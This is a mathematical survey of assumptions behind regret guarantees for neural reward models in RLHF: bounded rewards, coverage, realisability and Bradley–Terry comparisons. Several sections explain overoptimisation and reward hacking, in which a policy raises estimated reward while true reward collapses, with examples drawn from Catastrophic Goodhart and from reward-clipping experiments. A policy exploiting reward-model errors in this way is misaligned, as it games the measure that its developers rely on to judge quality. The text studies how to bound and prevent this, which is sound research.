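# Assumptions behind provable guarantees for neural-network reward regression: boundedness, coverage and realisability

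## What is estimated, and what a guarantee promises

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good the response is. Developers fit it to human judgements of past responses. They then use it to choose the best of several candidate responses, or to train a language model to produce responses with higher estimated reward, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both uses rely on the model's estimates, which are wrong for some prompts and responses.

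Statistical theory puts upper limits on the resulting loss of real quality. The theorems rest mainly on three assumptions: boundedness (rewards lie in a bounded range), coverage (the data contain enough of the responses that matter), and realisability (the network can represent the true reward function). Each assumption is used at a particular step in the argument, so the argument is explained first.

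### Regression from noisy samples

Regression means recovering an unknown function $f^*$ from noisy examples. Each input $x_1,\dots,x_n$ comes with a label equal to $f^*(x_i)$ plus random noise. The statistician chooses a function class, such as all networks of a given width and depth, and takes the member with the smallest average squared difference from the labels, a method called empirical risk minimisation. The chosen function may partly fit the noise and so do worse on new inputs.

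Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the basic reassurance in its simplest form, for a yes-or-no classifier. Fix the classifier before looking at the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error rate on $n$ independent examples differs from its true error rate by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$ that is about 1.4 percentage points. Training violates the "before looking" condition, because it searches for whichever classifier looks best on these very data. The standard repair is to make the inequality hold for every member of the class at once, which puts the size of the class inside the logarithm. For a class of a million classifiers, 1.4 points become 3.0. So even very large classes cost little. (Networks with real-valued weights form an infinite class. Proofs then count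 how many of its functions differ noticeably from one another, the covering number.)

All this requires the fresh inputs to come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Anyone who uses a reward model deliberately violates this requirement, because they want responses that differ from those in the data.

### Prompts, responses and two kinds of label

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ a response. The true reward $r^*(x,y)$ is an unknown function that gives the response's real quality as a value between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The meaning of "real quality" depends on the application. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) considers cases such as agreement with human preference and whether a proof passes a checker. The reward model $\hat r$ is the fitted estimate of $r^*$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ of each response to a prompt. The reference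 policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting language model, which usually generates the training responses.

The labels can be numerical scores. A rater or program gives response $y$ a score with mean $r^*(x,y)$, and fitting the reward model is then ordinary least-squares regression.

More often the labels are comparisons: a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. To get from such verdicts to a reward, nearly all the theory assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring $y$ to $y'$ is

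$$P(y \succ y'\mid x)=\frac{e^{r^*(x,y)}}{e^{r^*(x,y)}+e^{r^*(x,y')}}=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reward advantage of 1 means winning 73% of the time, and an advantage of 0 means winning half the time. Fitting means choosing the function in the class that makes the observed verdicts most probable. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, analyse scores and Bradley–Terry comparisons under the same objective; the two cases differ in how $r^*$ is estimated.

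The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every win probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to a constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) fixes this constant by convention, requiring the rewards for each prompt to sum to zero. The missing constant does not affect the choice among responses to one prompt, but without it the data cannot show whether the best answer to one prompt is better than the best answer to another. Comparisons do constrain the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward would raise that 73% to 88%, which can be checked against raters' verdicts.

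### Error, regret and the regularised policy

The usual measure of a reward model's accuracy is its mean squared error under the reference policy,

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y))^2\big].$$

For models fitted to comparisons, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the difference in reward between two sampled responses, which cancels the free constant. Huang, Block and colleagues concede that squared error may not be the tightest measure, in which case bounds based on it are looser than necessary.

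Accuracy is not the goal, though. The goal is a policy with high true reward. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of responses from $\pi$. The regret of the policy $\hat\pi$ actually obtained is

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi),$$

where $\pi^*$ is some comparison policy. It need not be the best policy there is. A promise to do nearly as well as a decent, well-documented policy may be available where a promise to match perfection is not.

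How does $\hat\pi$ come out of $\hat r$? The bluntest method always gives the response with the highest estimated reward. RLHF normally adds a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from $\pi$. Maximising estimated reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence has an exact solution:

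$$\hat\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

with $Z(x)$ there to make the probabilities sum to one. The number $\beta$ acts as a temperature. A large $\beta$ leaves the reference policy almost as it was, and as $\beta$ falls towards zero the probability piles up on whichever response has the highest estimate. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes $Z(x)$ and nothing else.

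The formula can also be inverted to give the reward for which a given policy would be optimal, up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used this in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the method substitutes the recovered reward into the Bradley–Terry formula, where $Z(x)$ cancels because both responses share a prompt. The policy then defines an implicit reward model, and theorems about reward error also apply to this model.

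### A guarantee is a conditional statement

Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove a fairly typical guarantee for a system that fits a reward model to $n$ comparisons and then optimises a policy against it, with a penalty stricter than KL for leaving the reference policy. Suppose that the true reward belongs to the class $\mathcal R$, that every function in $\mathcal R$ stays within $[0,R_{\max}]$, and that the set of available policies contains the one that would be optimal under the penalised true reward. Then, for any comparison policy and a penalty weight tuned to it, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

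$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;R_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}\;+\;\text{two further terms}.$$

The further terms account for the limited number of unlabelled prompts used to optimise the policy and for any optimisation error. $C$ is the average coverage coefficient, which grows as the comparison policy puts more probability on responses that are rare in the data.

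The probability $1-\delta$ is taken over the random draw of the dataset, so $1-\delta = 0.95$ does not mean that 95% of responses will be good. Regret is also an average over prompts, so it can be small even when the answers to a few prompts are terrible.

The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor, so the theorem gives the rate at which the bound shrinks more than its numerical value. Quadrupling the comparisons halves the main term. With $R_{\max}=1$, $C=2$, a million candidate functions, $\delta=0.05$ and 10,000 comparisons, the main term is 0.43 before the hidden constant, on a scale where the worst possible regret is 1. If one of the assumptions is false for a system, the theorem is still true but implies nothing about that system.

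Other guarantees have the same form but bound a different quantity. Wang and colleagues study a learner that gathers its own data over $T$ rounds. Under realisability, and again with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's total regret, including the KL penalty, grows only about as fast as $(\log T)^2$.

### From fit to value in three steps

The proof of such a bound begins with a concentration argument, similar to the one for classifiers above. It shows that $\hat r$ is close to $r^*$ on average over responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the source of the training data, with a squared error $\varepsilon^2$ that shrinks like $\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)/n$. This step uses realisability to ensure that the class contains a function with no systematic error, and boundedness to prevent any single sample from changing the average much. It also assumes that training finds the best-fitting function.

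Next the proof has to carry that accuracy over to a policy $\pi$ that produces other responses. An average over $\pi$ is an average over $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with each response reweighted by its density ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\,|\hat r-r^*|=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|\hat r-r^*|\right]\le\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2},$$

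where $C$ is now the coverage coefficient of $\pi$. This step uses coverage. Without it $C$ can be enormous and the inequality, while true, is useless.

What remains is to turn errors in reward into a loss of value. Write $\hat J$ for the average *estimated* reward of a policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, split the regret into three differences, in a way that is standard:

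$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is at most zero if $\hat\pi$ maximises the estimated reward. With a KL penalty, it is at most $\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi^*$ from the reference policy. The outer brackets are the reward errors under $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$, which the coverage argument above bounds. This step assumes that a single true reward exists, since $J$ has no meaning without one, and that the policy is optimised successfully.

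The last bracket is the hardest to bound. We can choose $\pi^*$ to be a policy the data cover well, but $\hat\pi$ is determined by where the estimate is high, including where it is high by mistake.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses, and consider two reward models for it.

| Response | Probability under reference policy | True reward | Estimate with errors spread out | Estimate with all its error on C |
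|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| B | 39% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 1% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Both models have a mean squared error of exactly 0.01. The model with spread-out errors is off by 0.1 everywhere and still ranks A first, so choosing by it gives zero regret. The other model has no error on 99% of the responses the reference policy produces, but choosing by it always gives C, the worst response, with a regret of 0.8 against A. Sampling from the reference policy would have given an average reward of 0.675.

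In the chain, the failure comes from the density ratio, which is 1/0.01 = 100 for a policy that always answers C. The transfer bound on that policy's reward error is therefore $\sqrt{100\times0.01}=1$. The actual error on C is also 1, so the bound is tight here, and an average error of 0.01 does allow an error this large.

A KL penalty softens the failure without removing it. The regularised policy, computed from the model that is wrong about C, behaves like this:

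| Temperature $\beta$ | Probability of C | Average estimated reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (reference policy) | 1% | 0.685 | 0.675 |
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.707 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.813 | 0.706 |
| 0.05 | 48% | 0.895 | 0.419 |
| 0.02 | 99.7% | 0.999 | 0.002 |

Estimated reward rises steadily from the top of the table to the bottom, while true reward rises a little and then collapses. This is called overoptimisation. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which true reward also rose and then fell as optimisation against a trained reward model continued.

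An error like the one on C can arise simply because C was never sampled. Fifty comparisons involve 100 sampled responses, and there is a 37% chance that none of them is C. In that case, the network's value for C is pure extrapolation.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues give an example in which a better function class cannot fix this. A safe response has reward 1/2, and the reference policy produces it half the time. Two rare responses, each with probability $1/(2n)$, have rewards 1 and 0. The class holds only two functions, the true reward and a copy with the two rare values swapped. Rewards are bounded and realisability holds exactly, yet with a probability that does not shrink as $n$ grows, none of the $n$ comparisons includes either rare response. Both functions then fit the data equally well, so the regression may return the wrong one.

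More data does not help either if it only repeats the same comparison. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which $n-1$ of the $n$ comparisons are between the same two. The remaining comparison is between one of these, with true reward −1, and a third response with true reward 0. The worse response wins that comparison about 27% of the time, and the fitted reward then ranks these two in the wrong order. For every $n$ above 1, the policy that maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expectation.

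## Bounded rewards and bounded noise

The word "bounded" covers four different assumptions in this literature, and a single theorem often makes several of them at once:

- The true reward is bounded, so $r^*$ always lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$.
- The fitted functions are bounded, so no reward model in the class can output a value outside some fixed range.
- The label noise is bounded, so a rater's score never misses the true reward by more than a fixed amount.
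- The reward is bounded on one side only, for instance with a ceiling but no floor.

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, require the fitted functions and the labels to lie in $[-1,1]$. The true function is the average label, so it is bounded too. Fan, Gu and Zhou (2022), in *How do noise tails impact on deep ReLU networks?*, bound the true function and clip the network's output but let the noise be unbounded. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, bound the reward from above but not from below, which excludes infinitely good responses but permits infinitely bad ones.

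The kind of label often determines whether noise needs a separate assumption. Scores on a scale from 1 to 10 are bounded, so their noise is too. The same holds for the verdict in a comparison, although the guarantees there include a factor exponential in the range of the underlying reward. Open-ended scores, such as profit or time spent reading, do need a separate assumption about noise.

### Where the bound enters the proof

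Boundedness does its work through concentration inequalities, which limit how far an average over $n$ independent samples can fall from its expected value. Let $Z$ be a random quantity with mean $\mu$ and let $\bar Z$ be its average over the samples. If $Z$ always lies in an interval of length $b$, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mu-\bar Z\;\le\; b\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

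Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance $v$ of $Z$. If $Z$ never lies further than $b$ from its mean, then with the same probability

$$\mu-\bar Z\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{b\log(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

In Bernstein's inequality, the range appears only in a term that shrinks like $1/n$, so the bound is much stronger when the variance is small. Both inequalities need some control of extreme values, because a value too rare to show up in the data could otherwise be large enough to move the mean.

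In reward regression, the quantity to control is the excess loss of a candidate $r$, meaning how much worse it fits a score than the true reward does. Write the score as $s=r^*+\xi$, where the noise $\xi$ averages zero for every prompt and response. Then

$$Z_r=(r-s)^2-(r^*-s)^2=(r-r^*)^2-2\,\xi\,(r-r^*).$$

The mean of $Z_r$ equals the squared error of $r$ because the noise term averages to zero. In the formula, bounds on the true reward and on the function class keep $r-r^*$ small, and a separate bound on the noise keeps $\xi$ small.

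Suppose the true reward $r^*$, the candidates and the scores all lie in $[0,R_{\max}]$. The fitted model $\hat r$ fits the data at least as well as $r^*$ does, so its average excess loss on the data is at most zero. With probability at least $1-\delta$, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its squared error $\varepsilon^2$ by $R_{\max}^2\sqrt{2L/n}$, where $L=\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)$ accounts for applying the inequality to every candidate in $\mathcal R$ at once.

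That is a square-root rate, and squared loss permits a better one. The second moment of $Z_r$ is

$$\mathbb E[(r-r^*)^4]+4\,\mathbb E[\xi^2(r-r^*)^2]\;\le\;2R_{\max}^2\,\mathbb E[(r-r^*)^2],$$

since $(r-r^*)^2$ is at most $R_{\max}^2$ and the variance of a score in $[0,R_{\max}]$ is at most $R_{\max}^2/4$. So the variance of the excess loss shrinks along with the error itself. A candidate close to the truth suffers nearly the same loss as the truth on every noisy score, and the noise mostly cancels in the difference. Putting this variance into Bernstein's inequality gives

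$$\varepsilon^2\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{4R_{\max}^2\,\varepsilon^2 L}{n}}+\frac{2R_{\max}^2L}{3n}.$$

The unknown error stands on both sides. Since $\sqrt{ab}\le (a+b)/2$, the square root is at most $\varepsilon^2/2+2R_{\max}^2L/n$, and moving the $\varepsilon^2/2$ to the left leaves

$$\varepsilon^2\;\le\;\frac{16}{3}\cdot\frac{R_{\max}^2\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Amortila and colleagues use this argument with the range fixed. They also prove a variant of one of their results with Hoeffding's inequality instead of Bernstein's, but its statistical term has the slower square-root rate. Jia (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Statistical Learning*, keeps the range explicit and extends the argument to data gathered one sample at a time, where earlier labels may influence which response comes next. Freedman's inequality replaces Bernstein's in this setting, and the error term again scales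 as the squared range times the logarithm of the class size.

For a class of a million functions and $\delta=0.05$, $L$ is 16.8 and the bounds come out as follows.

| Reward range | Samples | Squared error, Hoeffding | Squared error, Bernstein | Root of the Bernstein bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.058 | 0.0090 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 5.8 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.58 | 0.0090 | 0.095 |

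Making the reward range ten times wider multiplies the bound on squared error by 100, and offsetting that takes 100 times as much data. If the wider range is only a change of units, the guarantee is effectively unchanged, because regret also grows tenfold. The guarantee does become weaker when the rewards for most responses still differ by 1 or less and the range is wider only to include a rare disaster at −9. An error of 0.95 can then hide the differences that matter for most prompts.

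### Noise without a bound

The mildest relaxation of bounded noise is sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution: $P(|\xi|\ge t)\le 2e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$. The largest of $n$ such errors is around $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, or $4.3\sigma$ for 10,000 samples. Treating the noise as bounded at about that level weakens the guarantee only by logarithmic factors.

Heavier-tailed noise slows convergence. Fan and colleagues assume only that the average of $|\xi|^p$ is finite for some $p\ge2$, where $\xi$ is the noise. Power-law noise can satisfy this. Let $\rho$ be the root-mean-square stochastic error a network would have under sub-Gaussian noise, which falls like $1/\sqrt n$ for a network of fixed size. Under the weaker assumption, least squares has an error of order $\rho^{\,1-1/p}$. At $p=2$, a stochastic error that would have been 0.01 becomes roughly 0.1.

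Fan and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so the slower rate is not an artefact of a loose proof. They construct a network that fits the training data better than the true function does, because it bends sharply to pass near the outliers. The flexibility that makes networks good approximators also makes them vulnerable to this kind of noise. Linear regression keeps its usual rate whenever the noise has finite variance, since a straight line cannot move towards a single outlier without fitting the other points worse.

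One remedy is to change the loss. Huber's loss is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones:

$$\ell_\tau(u)=\begin{cases}u^2/2, & |u|\le\tau,\\ \tau|u|-\tau^2/2, & |u|>\tau.\end{cases}$$

Once a residual exceeds $\tau$ in size, increasing it further does not increase its influence on the fit. This introduces bias. If raters are usually a little too harsh and occasionally far too generous, their scores may average to the true mean, but a loss that limits the influence of the generous outliers will give an estimate below it. Fan and colleagues bound this bias by a multiple of $\tau^{1-p}$, while the stochastic error grows like $\rho\sqrt\tau$. The two balance at $\tau=\rho^{-2/(2p-1)}$, where the error is of order $\rho^{\,1-1/(2p-1)}$. For $p=2$ and $\rho=0.01$, that is about 0.046, roughly half the least-squares figure.

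The table gives the resulting rates for a network of fixed size, leaving out logarithmic factors and approximation error.

| Noise | Loss | Root-mean-square error shrinks like | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian | Squared | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| Four finite moments | Squared | $n^{-3/8}$ | 6.3 times |
| Four finite moments | Huber, $\tau$ tuned | $n^{-3/7}$ | 5.0 times |
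| Two finite moments | Squared | $n^{-1/4}$ | 16 times |
| Two finite moments | Huber, $\tau$ tuned | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times |
| Heavy-tailed but symmetric | Huber, $\tau$ fixed | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |

Symmetric noise restores the ordinary rate because discounting both tails equally creates no bias. With tuned Huber regression, the chance of an error $D$ times the usual size also falls exponentially in $D^2$, whereas with least squares it falls only as a power of $D$. But the right $\tau$ depends on $p$, which a developer would rarely know.

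The results above all assume that the true function and the network are bounded. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows the losses and rewards themselves to be unbounded, provided that each such quantity $X$ satisfies $P(|X|\ge t)\le 2e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$ for some scale $K$. The sub-Gaussian case is $\theta=2$, and any $\theta$ below 1 is heavy-tailed. The largest of $N$ such quantities grows like $(\log N)^{1/\theta}$. For a million candidates, this factor is $\sqrt{\log N}$, or 3.7, at $\theta=2$ and $(\log N)^2$, or 191, at $\theta=1/2$. Developers use a reward model to pick the candidate that looks best, which therefore becomes far more hazardous as the tail gets heavier.

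### Heavy-tailed error in the reward model

Even with well-behaved labels, the fitted reward model could overrate a few responses enormously. A KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can fail completely. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every $a>0$. Their result has these premises:

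1. Under the reference policy, the estimated reward has a finite mean and a heavy upper tail.
2. The true reward is light-tailed.
3. Text generation only appends tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so some policy can produce any desired reweighting of the texts.

Then there are policies with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy and arbitrarily high average estimated reward, but whose true reward is, in the limit, no better than the reference policy's. The theorem does not require the error to be independent of the true reward.

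Shifting the policy so that estimates above a high threshold $t$ occur with probability $c/t$ adds at least about $c$ to the average estimate, however large $t$ is. The KL divergence from the original policy is roughly $c/t$ times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability increased. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence tends to zero as $t$ grows. For $c=10$, we can compare a heavy tail, where estimates originally exceed $t$ with probability $e^{-\sqrt t}$, with a light one, where that probability is $e^{-t}$.

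| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.68 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.26 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0099 | 10.0 |

Every row raises the average estimate by at least 10. With the light tail, that always costs about 10 units of KL.

Bounding the fitted function prevents this, because the theorem then no longer applies. Bounding only the true reward is not enough, because bounded rewards are light-tailed and so still satisfy the second premise. When the KL divergence is close to zero, the true reward can hardly have changed.

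The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Under a heavy upper tail, the normalising constant $Z(x)$ in the formula for the regularised policy is infinite, so the penalised objective has no best policy and the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the estimate and the divergence both grow without limit, and then true reward might rise too. But they also show that the problem can occur without a KL penalty. If one keeps only the responses with estimates above a threshold, and the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then raising the threshold eventually gives no gain in true reward.

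Light tails alone do not guarantee success either. With an error that is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty drives the true reward up without limit. Independence matters a great deal here. In their counterexample the true reward is standard normal, and the reward model has normal error with variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1 and no error otherwise. A very high estimate then almost always belongs to a mediocre response with a lucky error. Selecting harder cannot push the average true reward past 1. (They give the limit as 0; a direct calculation gives 1.)

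Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, one of them with 7 billion parameters, are heavy-tailed. On 16,000 texts generated by a chat model, the larger model's rewards looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high reward. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward for 13.35 units of KL divergence. A network that reads texts of limited length has a largest possible output, so its tail cannot be heavy in the mathematical sense. But the tail could still look heavy up to very large values, which is what matters in practice, and a 2024 test of two small models can't settle whether this happens in current ones. Zhang and colleagues also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and had to create heavy tails artificially for some of their experiments.

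Their proposal is to replace the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$,

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^{\alpha}\right],$$

which punishes large density ratios much more severely. For the heavy-tailed column above, the order-2 divergence is 5.4, then 22, then 977, so the trick becomes dearer as $t$ grows. Zhang and colleagues prove that at any fixed Rényi budget the gain in estimated reward is finite. They also show that best-of-$n$ selection, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest estimate, inflates the estimate only at the rate $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. Both results limit the estimated reward. Neither shows that any of the gain is genuine.

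### Clipping and its bias

The more direct reply is to bound the reward model by clipping its output or passing it through a sigmoid. If every estimate lies in an interval of length $B$, then by Pinsker's inequality a policy at KL divergence $D$ from the reference can raise the average estimate by at most $B\sqrt{D/2}$. This gain vanishes as $D$ approaches zero, so the construction of Kwa and colleagues no longer works, as they acknowledge.

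Clipping a reward model's outputs does no harm when the true range is known. If $r^*$ lies in $[0,1]$ and the model outputs 7, replacing the 7 with 1 moves the estimate closer to the true reward, whatever that is. Clipping introduces bias when the ceiling is lower than some true rewards. Suppose one policy earns 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, while another always earns 4. The first has the higher average, 5 against 4, but clipping at 5 reduces its average to 2.5 and ranks it below the second. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which faces heavy-tailed financial returns and has no incentive to limit the size of a huge loss if its rewards are clipped. The ceiling is harder to choose with comparison data, which determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt and so provide no natural range.

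The bound also has to apply to each response's reward. Applying a sigmoid only to the *average* reward leaves the tail of the individual rewards in place, and Kwa and colleagues argue that near-optimal policies would then gain almost no true reward.

Experiments support clipping, but the shape of the bounding function matters. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), a lower reward ceiling reduced reward hacking (gains in estimated reward that do not reflect better responses), much as raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 did. Sigmoid-like functions centred on the rewards seen at the start of training did better than uncentred ones. A bounded function that rose slowly and then saturated abruptly was followed by reward hacking later in training.

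The KL penalty may also need clipping, because it contains the logarithm of a density ratio, which can be arbitrarily large even when all rewards lie in $[0,1]$. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) clips this logarithm so that concentration inequalities apply, which adds a separate term to the error bound for the difference between the clipped and exact penalties.

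A bounded reward model can still be badly wrong, as in the earlier example with three responses, where every estimate lay between 0 and 1. The share of responses with estimates near the top of the range also matters. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) scale estimates to $[0,1]$ and model the probability that an estimate is within $u$ of the maximum as $u^{1/\kappa}$. With $\kappa=1/4$, the average estimate is 0.2 and high scores are very rare, so there is much to gain by pursuing them. With $\kappa=4$, the average is 0.8 and nearly a third of responses score above 0.99. Hard selection can then add at most 0.2 to the average estimate, while still exposing the policy to errors among the top scores. Hsu and colleagues therefore favour aggressive selection in the first case and cautious selection in the second. They compare upper bounds on regret, so the actual regrets could be ordered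 differently.

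## The cost of a wide reward range when the data are comparisons

A reward range ten times wider takes about 100 times as much data with numerical scores, but the standard argument can require millions of times as much with comparisons. This is because raters' verdicts only give information about win probabilities, which barely change as the reward gap grows once one response is much better than the other.

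### From win probabilities back to rewards

Learning the win probabilities themselves is cheap. Let $P^*$ be the true probability that one response beats another, and $\hat P$ the probability under the fitted Bradley–Terry model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, use a lemma which implies that a maximum-likelihood fit to $n$ independent comparisons satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

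$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat P-P^*)^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{4\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The lemma needs realisability, but the reward range does not appear in it. The range comes in when the proof turns win probabilities back into rewards. Write $\Delta^*$ for the true reward gap between the two responses and $\hat\Delta$ for the fitted gap. By the mean value theorem, $\hat P-P^*=\sigma'(c)\,(\hat\Delta-\Delta^*)$ for some $c$ between the two gaps. The slope of the logistic function is $\sigma'(c)=1/(2+e^{c}+e^{-c})$, so if neither gap exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size,

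$$|\hat\Delta-\Delta^*|\;\le\;\big(2+e^{R_{\max}}+e^{-R_{\max}}\big)\,|\hat P-P^*|.$$

The last column below gives the number of comparisons at which these two inequalities guarantee a root-mean-square error of 0.5 in reward gaps, for a million candidate functions and $\delta=0.05$.

| Largest reward gap | Win probability at that gap | Inverse slope | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 5.1 | 7,000 |
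| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 6.1 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 130 billion |

A change of units can't rescue the guarantee here, as it could with scores, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale of the rewards.

The argument above overstates the error because it ignores that verdicts become less noisy as they become more lopsided. If raters compare a single pair $n$ times, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly $\sqrt{(2+e^{\Delta}+e^{-\Delta})/n}$, which grows with only the square root of the inverse slope. For a gap of 5 and 10,000 comparisons, this is 0.12, whereas dividing the worst-case standard error of a win rate, 0.005, by the slope gives 0.75. The exponent can therefore be halved, but the growth is still exponential.

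The number of comparisons needed to tell two rewards apart depends on which pairs the raters see. Suppose two candidate responses have rewards 5 and 6, and raters compare each of them only with a baseline of reward 0. The candidates win 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and separating those rates by two standard errors takes about 2,050 comparisons per candidate, or 4,100 in total. If raters instead compare the candidates with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 19 comparisons are enough to distinguish that rate from 50% by the same margin.

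### The factor in published bounds

Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is a linear function $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$ of $d$ known features, with $\|\phi\|\le L$ and $\|\theta\|\le B$. They bound the parameter error by $C\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$, where $C$ contains a factor exponential in $LB$. This factor comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood, which the proof must bound from below because a flat likelihood leaves the parameters undetermined. For the logistic function this curvature equals the slope $\sigma'$, which shrinks exponentially as the difference in reward between the two responses grows.

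Luo and colleagues state the corresponding constants explicitly in their analysis of neural networks. Their bound on the squared error is proportional to $\kappa_0/\kappa_2$, where $\kappa_0$ is the largest absolute log-probability of any verdict and $\kappa_2$ is the smallest curvature of the log-probability, both taken over reward gaps up to some limit. Under Bradley–Terry, the ratio is 6.7 for a limit of 1, about 750 for a limit of 5, and 220,000 for a limit of 10. Their regret bound raises this ratio to a power between 1/3 and 1, which is larger when near-ties between the best response and its rivals are rarer. Rarer near-ties therefore make the bound shrink faster with $n$ but also grow faster with the reward range.

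Other models of comparison have the same problem. Luo and colleagues also cover the Thurstonian model, which replaces the logistic function with the normal distribution function. The normal distribution has thinner tails, so the inverse curvature grows roughly like $e^{\Delta^2/2}$.

The guarantee by Huang, Zhan and colleagues quoted earlier contains $e^{2R_{\max}}$, although the conversion above introduces a factor of only about $e^{R_{\max}}$. The exact exponent in a published theorem depends partly on how the theorem is proved.

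### When raters nearly always agree

Chen and colleagues point to questions with a unique correct solution. If every competent rater prefers the correct answer, its win probability is 1. No finite reward gap produces that probability under Bradley–Terry, so the bounded-range assumption is false. If raters err once in 1,000 comparisons, the gap is finite but still large, at 6.9.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a bound on rewards limits how consistently raters can prefer one response to another. Theorems that assume this model and place rewards in $[0,1]$ imply that, for every pair of responses, raters choose the worse one at least about 27% of the time. This is hard to believe when the pair is a correct and an incorrect answer to an arithmetic question.

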